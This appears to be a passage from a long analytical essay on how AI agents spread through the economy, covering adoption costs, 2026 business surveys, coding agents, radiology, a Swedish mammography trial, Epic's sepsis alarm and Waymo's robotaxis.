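Offices already have software, documents and procedures designed for people. An agent that can read a screen and type can use them as they are, and it can write programs that are missing. An improvement in agents then lowers F for insurers, landlords and town councils at once.

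Suppose an agent saves a landlord $2 on each repair request it handles, but the landlord must pay programmers $100,000 a year to connect it to the firm's records. The landlord needs 50,000 requests a year to break even. If the agent does the programming for $5,000 a year, the landlord needs only 2,500. The argument therefore matters most for small and unusual domains, which no software company would have found worth serving.

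Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a small example in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). For years he had wanted help building a tool to search his own writing, but he had always given up when something went wrong. In January 2026, an agent copied his website, installed the software, and built a search system with its own interface in under an hour.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander argues that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire technicians, security experts and makers of specialist software. He argues that sufficiently capable AI could do all of that work itself and plan the staff training, so a company might sign a contract one day and have the AI start integrating itself the next.

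In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares human-level AI to skilled, enterprising immigrants. Such immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately without anyone redesigning it for them, and he expects human-level AI to do the same. The comparison fits programmers better than surgeons, who generally have to pass local exams and repeat some supervised training before operating in a new country.

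In *Thoughts on AI progress* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that if models really were like people on a server, firms would adopt them faster than they hire human employees. He therefore regards slow diffusion as an excuse for models that can't yet learn on the job as people do. He expects AI with that ability within a decade or two. On his account, the argument that agents will enter new domains is sound but describes agents that did not exist in 2025.

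### Shared learning, upgrades and running costs

Patel also expects copies of an agent to merge what they learn. If one copy worked out how an unusual tax form works, every other copy could know it by the next day, whereas human accountants each have to learn it themselves. This would ease one of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits, because organisations that pool their supervised cases can show much sooner that an agent is safe. But hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier train a shared model on confidential records, so how much the copies can share depends partly on contracts and privacy law.

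The AI Futures Project adds that AI may eventually need far fewer examples. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and the group sees no reason why AI should always be slower. This is a good argument about learning, but an agent that mastered a task after ten examples would still need as many supervised cases as a slower learner to show that its serious errors are rare.

Agents are also easier to upgrade. A factory owner who wanted better motors had to buy and install them, but a firm that uses an agent gets the new model through its existing connection. However, the firm tested the old model, so its records are a weaker guide to how often the new one fails. A fault in an update could also reach every customer in the same week.

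Falling running costs help up to a point, which Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, make precise. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI when

c + wv < w

where w is the wage for the hour that a person would need to do the task, c is the cost of computing, and v is the fraction of an hour that a person spends reviewing and correcting the AI's work. If the wage is $50, computing costs $5 and review takes 12 minutes, the AI's work costs $15. If computing becomes fifty times cheaper, the cost falls only to $10.10, because the review still costs $10. Beyond that, the saving depends on reducing the checking cost, which takes more reliable agents or cheaper ways to verify their work.

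### What its holders expect to happen first

Even strong believers in this view do not expect every domain to open at once. Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI would automate much ordinary work before it could replace scientists. They listed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, only one of which was among the five most important. The tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They expected AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades.

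In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought robotics might take longer than office work, and that regulation or public choice could easily slow adoption in medicine and law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted disruption to entry-level office jobs within one to five years, according to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha's summary of an essay Amodei published in January 2026.

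Alexander's forecast is the easiest to check. He estimates the gap between when AI becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He attributes nearly all of the probability of a longer gap to regulation. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful.

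AI researchers have generally expected a much longer gap. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second estimate is unstable, since an earlier round of the survey put it at 2164, and the answers also depend on how the question is worded.

The economist Arnold Kling doubts that AI will spread as easily as Alexander thinks. He observes in *AI links, 6/21/2026* (2026) that the best users of AI can do things he can't, and he does not expect their skills to spread soon. That matters less if agents come to need less skill to direct, as Alexander assumes they will. American payroll data don't yet show who is right. Esposito and Zhang found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its hiring or job losses up to the first quarter of 2026, but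 most people had only just started using agents by then.

### The costs that an agent cannot write away

Clark's search tool was an easy case because he owned the website and the computer, so nobody else had to agree. Many domains have fixed costs that better software doesn't remove.

An agent can prepare a licence application, but a regulator or professional body has to grant it. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, replies that many jobs need no government approval, and that success in those jobs will provide the evidence needed to win approval for others. He puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's driverless taxis at only about five years. But a medical regulator can learn little from an agent's good record in customer service about how often it would make dangerous prescribing errors.

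Liability is a similar obstacle, because an agent owns nothing and can't pay damages. Its maker could promise to cover losses, and would probably know the error rate better than any customer. This promise would make agents easier to adopt, but the maker or its insurer would face many claims at once if an update went wrong.

Some customers also prefer to be served by people. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks automated more and more of its coffee-making and then reversed course, though machines could easily make a standard cup. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that tastes change, noting that live actors once had no competition but the market for television and film is now at least 20 times as large as the market for theatre. Starbucks is also a single company selling a small treat, so its experience is weak evidence about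 what people want from a tax office.

Barnett and colleagues' argument about physical work depends on robots. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, but a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Robots with a human shape could also use existing stairs, doors and tools, which would extend the drop-in argument from office work to physical work. Unlike copies of software, however, each additional robot must be manufactured and maintained. The AI Futures Project concedes that firms face more barriers where they must build robots and refit factories, although it expects them to overcome these with AI's help. Humanoid robots are still mostly in trials.

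Authority inside an organisation may be the hardest of these costs to judge. An agent that can read the accounts still needs someone's permission to pay an invoice or change a price. A company that gives it such powers usually has to change other people's jobs as well, and that kind of co-invention delayed the most complicated computing centres in the 1990s. OpenAI's own business is evidence on both sides. It had relied on engineers it sent to clients to connect AI to their systems. *ChatGPT Work Turns OpenAI's Deployment Army Into Software* (Ellison, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought Northslope in July 2026 and a day later launched an agent meant to do much of that work. OpenAI needed the engineers for a while, but it evidently believes that much of their work was information work.

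Employees can also start using AI without waiting for their managers to approve it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it, and argues that the boldest adopters will determine the pace of adoption. But the doctors used it for advice, and still made the decisions and signed the prescriptions themselves.

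According to Ojha's summary, Amodei argues that start-ups will either connect slow organisations to AI or replace them. This has some historical support, since the full gains from electric motors came mainly in new factories. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. But that took twenty years, many of the new firms owed little to computers, and no start-up can replace a court or an election office.

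### Can a domain refuse?

Barnett and colleagues have a good explanation for why some countries could hold back nuclear power. They argue that a technology is easy to refuse if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, as coal and gas did. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

This test gives a mixed result for agents. The substitute for an agent is usually a person who already does the job, often with AI's help. Refusing to use agents will be expensive where the person costs far more. But where checking the agent's work uses up most of the saving, a profession or regulator could keep agents out for a long time at little cost.

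Barnett and colleagues also argue that a country that rejects AI will fall far behind the others. The argument is much more convincing for a whole economy than for a single domain, because a country could automate its offices and factories, keep human judges, and lose little output. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, rejects their determinism altogether in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

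### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that AI will improve and that fitting it to a domain is costly. Narayanan expects the remaining barriers to fall over perhaps a couple of decades, which is within the range that Erdil and Barnett gave. The two sides disagree about what the fixed cost consists of. If it is mostly information work, such as writing software, reading manuals and training staff, agents can do that work and the fixed cost will fall almost everywhere. If it is mostly getting permission and making physical changes, agents will make only a small part of it cheaper.

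Suppose agents cut the information part of F by 95% and leave the rest unchanged. In a domain where information work is 80% of F, F falls to 24% of its old value, and users with about a quarter of the old break-even volume can adopt. Where information work is only 20% of F, F falls to 81%, and few new users can adopt.

The cases from earlier technologies differ in the same way. Some computing centres kept their mainframes because small software firms had too few customers to justify rewriting their programs, and a coding agent would have removed that obstacle. Factory owners were waiting for sound buildings to wear out, and an agent would not have sped that up. In primary care, Medicare's payment rule held back remote visits until 2020, and since then the main limit has probably been that doctors need to examine their patients in person.

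People who run AI companies accept part of the opposing argument. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that AI was moving faster than past technologies, but that the part of a job left to people would limit the speed of the whole. *AI's most important number has never been measured* shows that output per person can rise at most fivefold if people must still do a fifth of knowledge work, and at most tenfold if they must do a tenth. Published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures how much human work is necessary.

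Nobody seems to have measured the make-up of F either. Companies that install agents could do this by recording how many weeks of each project go to building and connecting software, and how many to waiting for approvals, contracts and equipment. If the building time shrinks with each new model but projects still take as long, the main obstacle is permission or physical change.

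## Where AI agents are at work in 2026

Most statistics on AI at work record only whether a firm uses AI, so a company where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agents process most of its invoices. A few studies estimate how many hours people spend using AI, and fewer try to count the firms that run agents. The results differ widely.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The share of employers that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the results. In May 2026, when the national figure was 19.8%, the share was 39.7% in information, 33.9%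 in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

Only about one in ten businesses responds to the Census Bureau's survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on 117,000 responses to a longer set of AI questions, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. Chance errors are therefore small, but firms that respond may differ from those that don't. The survey also leaves out farms. The wording of the question matters even more. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of American firms used AI "to produce goods or services" and 17% used it in any business function. The Census Bureau switched from the narrower question to the broader one in November 2025. Since October 2026, because of an executive order,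 its form has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The share of firms reporting use was 24.6% before that change and 24.2% just after it, so the new name does not seem to have confused people.

Estimates of AI use in the United States vary widely between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of senior executives put the share of firms at 78%. TechInformed attributes much of the gap to firm size, because the executives' figure gives more weight to big employers, and firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs. Firm size can't explain the whole gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share rose only to 32% when the Census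 researchers weighted their own results by employment. The rest probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as use.

Other countries' statistics agencies break their results down by industry in more detail:

| Country | All firms | Information and communication | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, spring 2026 | 19.2% | 42.3% | 9.2% |
| United Kingdom, June 2026 | 35% | 58% | 13% |
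| Finland, spring 2026 | 55% | 96% | 32% |

The Canadian figures come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), which had 9,251 responses from a sample of 21,105. The British figures come from the ONS, the national statistics office, whose overall figure covers firms with ten or more staff. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers a separate British survey of 3,503 telephone interviews, which had a fairly similar result. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, gives that result as 32%, double the previous year's. Finland's overall figure comes from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), and the construction figure comes from the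 agency's longer Finnish release, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026*.

Levels of AI use are not comparable between countries. In wholesale trade, 71% of Finnish firms and 7.9% of Canadian firms reported using AI, a difference too large to be entirely real. Canadian firms had to say whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services, a narrow question like the one behind the lower American figure. The ranking of industries is more reliable, with information businesses at or near the top everywhere and construction at or near the bottom.

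### How many hours people use it

Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports a European Central Bank survey in which 44% of employed people used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily. Weekly use can mean very little time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a forty-hour week. Nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives are not typical workers, but British firms also describe fairly light use. The ONS found that 10% of those that use AI use it extensively.

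The most detailed evidence on tasks comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). It draws on four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 American adults. Workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked the ones they performed and the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. Adoption was above 20% in four out of five occupations, but above 70% in only one out of six, and no single task passed 70%. So even among people doing nearly the same work, many use AI and many don't. The respondents came from a paid online panel and reported their own use, though the sample matches official statistics on jobs and earnings quite closely.

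Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure of how much work AI does. A person may spend an hour editing a report with a chatbot, but only two minutes assigning an agent an hour of work. A survey of hours of use would therefore miss most of what agents do.

### How much work agents do alone

In *The state of AI in 2026*, a widely quoted survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

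These figures can't be read as shares of all firms. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with a quarter of firms in the Census survey, so McKinsey's sample is evidently much further along. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as scaling, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. The comparison with the previous year is more useful, because the same weaknesses probably affected both surveys. Smaller organisations fell further behind, which suggests that the fixed cost of adaptation is still high. If agents were already doing most of the work of fitting themselves into a business, smaller organisations should have started to catch up.

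Some companies that use AI agents heavily don't know how widely they use them. In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed managers at four companies that ranked highly in a Fortune survey. The managers at Salesforce, which sells agents, and Kyndryl, a technology services company, didn't know how many of their workflows involved agents. Salesforce had cut its own agents from hundreds to a few because it had "chased too much all at once". The mining company Freeport-McMoRan gave the most concrete example, which was in invoicing rather than mining. Its invoices are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line, and the company says it saved a significant amount.

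*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from August 2025. In 39% of them, the user handed over a complete task with little further discussion, up from 27% eight months earlier. Among businesses that connected their own software directly to Claude, 77% of uses were automated in this way or in a loop where the user only gave feedback. The data cover one company's customers and are more than a year old. A "complete task" may be as small as writing one paragraph, so the figures show how much people delegate but not how many steps the model takes alone.

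It is also hard to tell from a chat log what job the work was for, because a program that sorts conversations has the text but usually not the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues point out that one such program classified over 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. When they compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, every correlation between the four sources was below 0.4.

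### Why software came first

Programming leads in nearly all of this evidence. It accounted for 36% of the Claude conversations and an even larger share of business customers' use. The adoption condition explains this quite well, because programming rates highly on almost every term.

Code is text, and a company already keeps it in files that an agent can open. Those files contain much of what a newcomer needs to know about the work, so F is low. In other fields, Appel and colleagues suspect, some firms will first have to reorganise their data and collect knowledge scattered among their staff. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code in seconds, so most mistakes do limited damage if someone finds them before release, and D is small. Outside fields such as medical devices, a company rarely needs permission to change its own software.

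Automatic tests may matter most, because they reduce the cost of checking an agent's work. Esposito and Zhang's comparison of costs shows how much they can save. Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour and an agent uses $15 of computing on a task that would take the programmer an hour. If a person needs 50 minutes to review the result, the agent's work costs $65, which is $5 more than having the programmer do the task. If tests catch most errors and review takes 10 minutes, it costs $25.

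Clerical work, which is also mostly text, is a useful test of this explanation. Researchers who score occupations by how much AI could help with them rate it highly, but Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use AI less than those scores predict. They suggest that some clerical workers have modest technical skills and that privacy and compliance rules hold others back. Workers with a lot of autonomy use AI more than predicted. So it seems to matter who can block its use, as the adoption condition implies.

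Writing fits less well, since no automatic test can measure whether a letter is good. Yet among American firms whose staff use generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing, according to Bonney and colleagues. Someone writing a letter can read a draft in a minute and remains in control of it, so a task only needs to be text-based for AI to be useful as an assistant. Tests and reversible errors matter more when the agent works alone. Software also leads because AI companies employ many programmers and naturally built tools for work they understood.

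### Where the extra code goes

If agents had removed the main obstacle to making software, there should now be much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study on which Narayanan and Kapoor based their argument about software engineers. They combined activity data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of when each one used AI tools, and compared users with similar non-users. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

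The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The figures for lines and pull requests come from LeadDev, and those for projects and releases from MIT Sloan. LeadDev puts the rise in releases at 20%.

Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps that remain, such as reviewing changes and fitting them together. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which Demirer and colleagues read as a sign that the two are strong complements. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would be useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified version of the standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If both kinds of effort matter equally at the start,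 output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI's part of the work, H is the amount of the human part, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A unlimited raises it by only 26%, which is close to the increase in releases. Further improvement in writing code would therefore add almost nothing. If A rose eightfold and the human steps also went twice as fast, output would rise by about 150%.

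The next bottleneck in software is probably review, testing and the decision to release. After that it may be demand, because people have only so much time for apps. One study found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

Both results could understate the effect of agents. Software is often released months after the code is written, so some of the extra work may not have reached users yet. App marketplaces also miss software that companies write for themselves, which seems to be growing more common. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. On the other hand, developers who adopt agents early may be more ambitious than those they are matched with, which would exaggerate the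 effect of the tools.

### Where agents are scarce

In Canada, 4.5% of businesses in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting used AI, the lowest share of any industry, followed by wholesale trade and construction. Bick and colleagues found that people used AI least for manual tasks and tasks that involve direct contact with people or equipment.

The surveys offer little evidence that regulation or public refusal keeps AI out of most of these industries. Statistics Canada found that 40% of all businesses considered AI irrelevant to them, while 13.4% named privacy or security as a barrier and 10.6% named cost. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports similar answers from the Census survey. Firms with no plans to use AI mostly called it "not applicable", and the next most common reason was not knowing what it could do.

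The barriers that firms report are a poor guide to what keeps them from using AI. Canadian information businesses use AI more than any other industry, and they also complain more about privacy, cost and regulation. Presumably firms discover these problems only when they try AI, so a builder who has never tried an agent would have none to report.

"Not relevant" could also mean two things. The owner of a small roofing company may have judged correctly that a program can't repair a roof, in which case g is close to zero. Or the owner may not know that an agent could prepare estimates and chase late payments. *AI adoption insights*, an Australian government publication, favours the second reading. Fewer than 30% of Australian construction and agriculture businesses use AI, and the publication attributes this to context rather than capability. It also reports that 19% of small and medium-sized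 firms said they didn't know how to use AI. If the second reading is right, these firms are misjudging their own needs, much as power companies misjudged farmers' needs in 1935.

The best explanation for the lack of agents in building work is a missing complement, a capable robot. Agents work through computers, so they can't lay bricks without one, however cheap they become. The technology to handle the industry's paperwork exists and nobody forbids it, so the likeliest obstacle there is a fixed cost spread over too few invoices. Freeport-McMoRan avoids this problem because it is so large. But size explains only part of the difference in adoption, since 19.9% of the smallest Canadian firms use AI, compared with only 27.8% of those with 100 or more employees. Farming probably faces both obstacles.

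Refusal is a more plausible explanation for low use in personal care, where Bick and colleagues think responsibility and liability may limit use. Kent Applied reports that American nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. But much of a care worker's day is physical, so these facilities would use AI less even if nobody objected to it. Healthcare as a whole uses AI about as much as the average American industry, which suggests that danger to patients does not prevent its use for office work.

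### Robots run by general models

If a lack of robots is holding back AI in building and farming, progress in robotics matters more there than further progress in AI writing. The ONS found that 2% of British firms with ten or more staff used AI for robotics in June 2026, while 18% used large language models.

Two results from November 2026 measure how well general models control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

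The factory result is impressive for a machine doing real work, but 96% is low for a production line. If the figure applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift fails 40 times. If a worker needs three minutes to fix each failure, that takes two hours per shift, and the robot still has to pay for itself. Mistakes are also harder to undo in construction, where a badly placed beam can't simply be picked up and packed again like a dropped part. Builders also lack the quick automatic tests that programmers use to check their work.

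### Skipped or only late?

Low use of AI in an industry in 2026 doesn't show whether AI will skip that industry or reach it late, just as low use of electric motors in factories in 1899 didn't show which would happen there. Changes over time are slightly more informative. In Canada, AI use tripled in two years among both urban businesses, from 6.7% to 21.0%, and rural ones, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Urban businesses had passed 9.9% by about the end of 2024, so rural businesses were roughly a year and a half behind. That looks like a delay, but rural use could still level off at a lower share, because two groups can grow at the same rate for years before one of them stops.

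A larger problem is that these surveys count the firms that use AI, but firms adopt agents for some tasks and not others. If every construction company in Finland used AI to write emails and check contracts by 2030, the statistics would show complete adoption, even if people still did all of the building.

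## Does danger keep AI out? Medicine and driving

Medicine and driving are good tests of whether danger keeps AI out. In both fields, errors can kill, regulators can refuse permission, and companies were trying to introduce AI long before ChatGPT. If danger were the deciding factor, AI should have made very little progress in either.

### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

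Only 25 AI radiology devices were on the American market that year, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). The FDA, the US medical device regulator, has since approved 1,357 AI devices, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Yet the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

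Hinton was closer to right about the technology than about the jobs, and he has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* concludes that AI now matches or exceeds doctors at reading images. *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists' services*, a note from the law firm Reed Smith, adds that the programs do this in narrow tasks under controlled conditions. One program looks for strokes and another for lung nodules, but a radiologist has to notice whatever is in the image.

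Radiologists also do much besides reading images. Researchers who timed them at three Vancouver hospitals in 2012 found that they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, carrying out procedures and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the reading instantly and everything else took as long as before, each radiologist could handle at most 57% more work.

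The actual gain in output seems to have been close to zero. Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent* cites a study in which the average American radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. That average could hide some improvement, because it includes radiologists who had no AI and because scans may have become more complicated. The data also predate most of the software that drafts whole reports. Some sellers never promised to save time. More than 2,100 American hospitals have installed Qure.ai's products, and its founder told Issue Number One that the company mainly offers earlier diagnosis.

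Liability and payment also limit the time savings. The radiologist who signs a report is liable for it, so a careful one reads the whole scan whatever the software found, and checking then takes nearly as much work as the original job. Medicare pays for the doctor's reading but rarely pays extra for the software. An exception began in the early 2000s, when Medicare added a fee for an older kind of program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and within about ten years most American screening clinics used one. A 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that the programs had not made radiologists more accurate.

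Both obstacles can be overcome. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the image. Its maker accepted liability for the program's errors, and Medicare later set a payment for the test.

Radiologists' high pay is weaker evidence against Hinton than it looks. The population is ageing and doctors order more scans, but entry to the profession is limited. According to Marit Health, American training places for all doctors grew by 69% between 2010 and 2025, while radiology places grew by 33%. Pay would have risen under these conditions even if AI had helped a lot. The flat number of examinations per day is better evidence, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a company can automate a task long before anyone can automate the job. It gives less support to their emphasis on safety rules, since the FDA approved about a thousand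 of these devices.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is the best-tested case of AI taking over part of a radiologist's job. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, software gave each mammogram in one group a risk score. A single radiologist then read the lower-risk images, two radiologists read the highest-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is normal in Sweden.

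In interim results from the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the ordinary screening group. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and produced no more false alarms.

The two percentages may make the AI look slightly better than it is. Each counts the cancers found at screening as a share of all those found then or before the next screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. The groups were almost the same size, but the AI group had 65 more cancers in total. Ordinary reading would presumably have found some of these at the next round, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding such cancers raises the percentage automatically. Cancers diagnosed between screenings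 are a stricter test because screening missed them or they grew quickly. They were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the AI group did at least as well with little more than half the reading.

A missed breast cancer can kill, but a large trial got AI into screening. The trial made sense because screening is standardised and millions of women have it. In the adoption condition, q is very large and p is measurable. Sweden also had a second radiologist reading each mammogram, whom AI could replace. American clinics usually have only one, so the same software might find more cancers there but would save much less labour. The trial fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will take some tasks in a field and leave others. It also suggests that danger slows AI mainly by making people want more evidence, which a big enough field can provide.

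### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Hospitals were much less careful with software that predicts sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of American hospital deaths. The medical records company Epic sells a program that gives each patient a risk score every 20 minutes. Unlike MYCIN, it needs no typing, because it takes its data from the patient's record. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

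Epic's own fact sheet put the program's accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This measure is the chance that the program scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 stays in their own hospitals, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

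The alarms were even less useful than that figure suggests. The program flagged 6,971 stays, but only about one alarm in eight was right, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Doctors had usually already noticed the sepsis in the patients it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic's number was not dishonest, but it depended on how Epic defined sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used the codes hospitals use for billing, which he considered too imprecise to help patients. The more interesting flaw, which statisticians call label leakage, was that the program counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score goes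 up, and the program appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the leak on 77,582 stays by cutting off the program's predictions at earlier and earlier moments:

| Predictions counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
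| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

The program did no better than chance at the only point where a warning would have given doctors new information. The last test is harsh because it gives the program only a few hours of data on many patients. It also covers only one medical centre, and Malcom reports that accuracy varies between hospitals. Epic rebuilt the program in 2022, partly to reduce its reliance on antibiotic orders.

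Narayanan and Kapoor use this program to show why people should adopt AI slowly in dangerous work, but hospitals adopted it quickly. Hundreds of them switched on an alarm for a deadly condition that the FDA had never cleared, before anyone outside the company had published a serious test of it. Switching it on cost little because the records system was already there, and a bad prediction looked harmless because a doctor still made every decision. The speed of adoption supports the view that AI is adopted wherever the fixed cost is low. The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the benefit, because wide adoption produced few extra diagnoses.

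### From promises to robotaxis

Driverless cars are a well-known example of AI arriving later than predicted. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Lyft's president predicted that they would carry most Lyft passengers within five years, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

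Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, received California's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel in October 2018 (Hawkins, 2018, *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*). It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco a few years later. Arizona required few permits, and Waymo still didn't open there until 2020, so most of the delay until then came from the difficulty of driving, not from the rules.

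Growth since then has been fast. According to figures collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch, Waymo provided 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026. In November 2026 it had 4,488 vehicles and operated in 15 metropolitan areas. At the March ride count, that fleet would average about 16 rides per vehicle per day. Waymo had aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but FutureSearch thinks it will almost certainly miss that target. Its cars drive about 6 million miles a week, roughly 0.01% of all American driving.

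Rules affect where robotaxis go next. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that expansion is much slower where a city or state has no rules for them. A company can comply with a strict rule, but it may have nobody to ask for permission where no rule exists.

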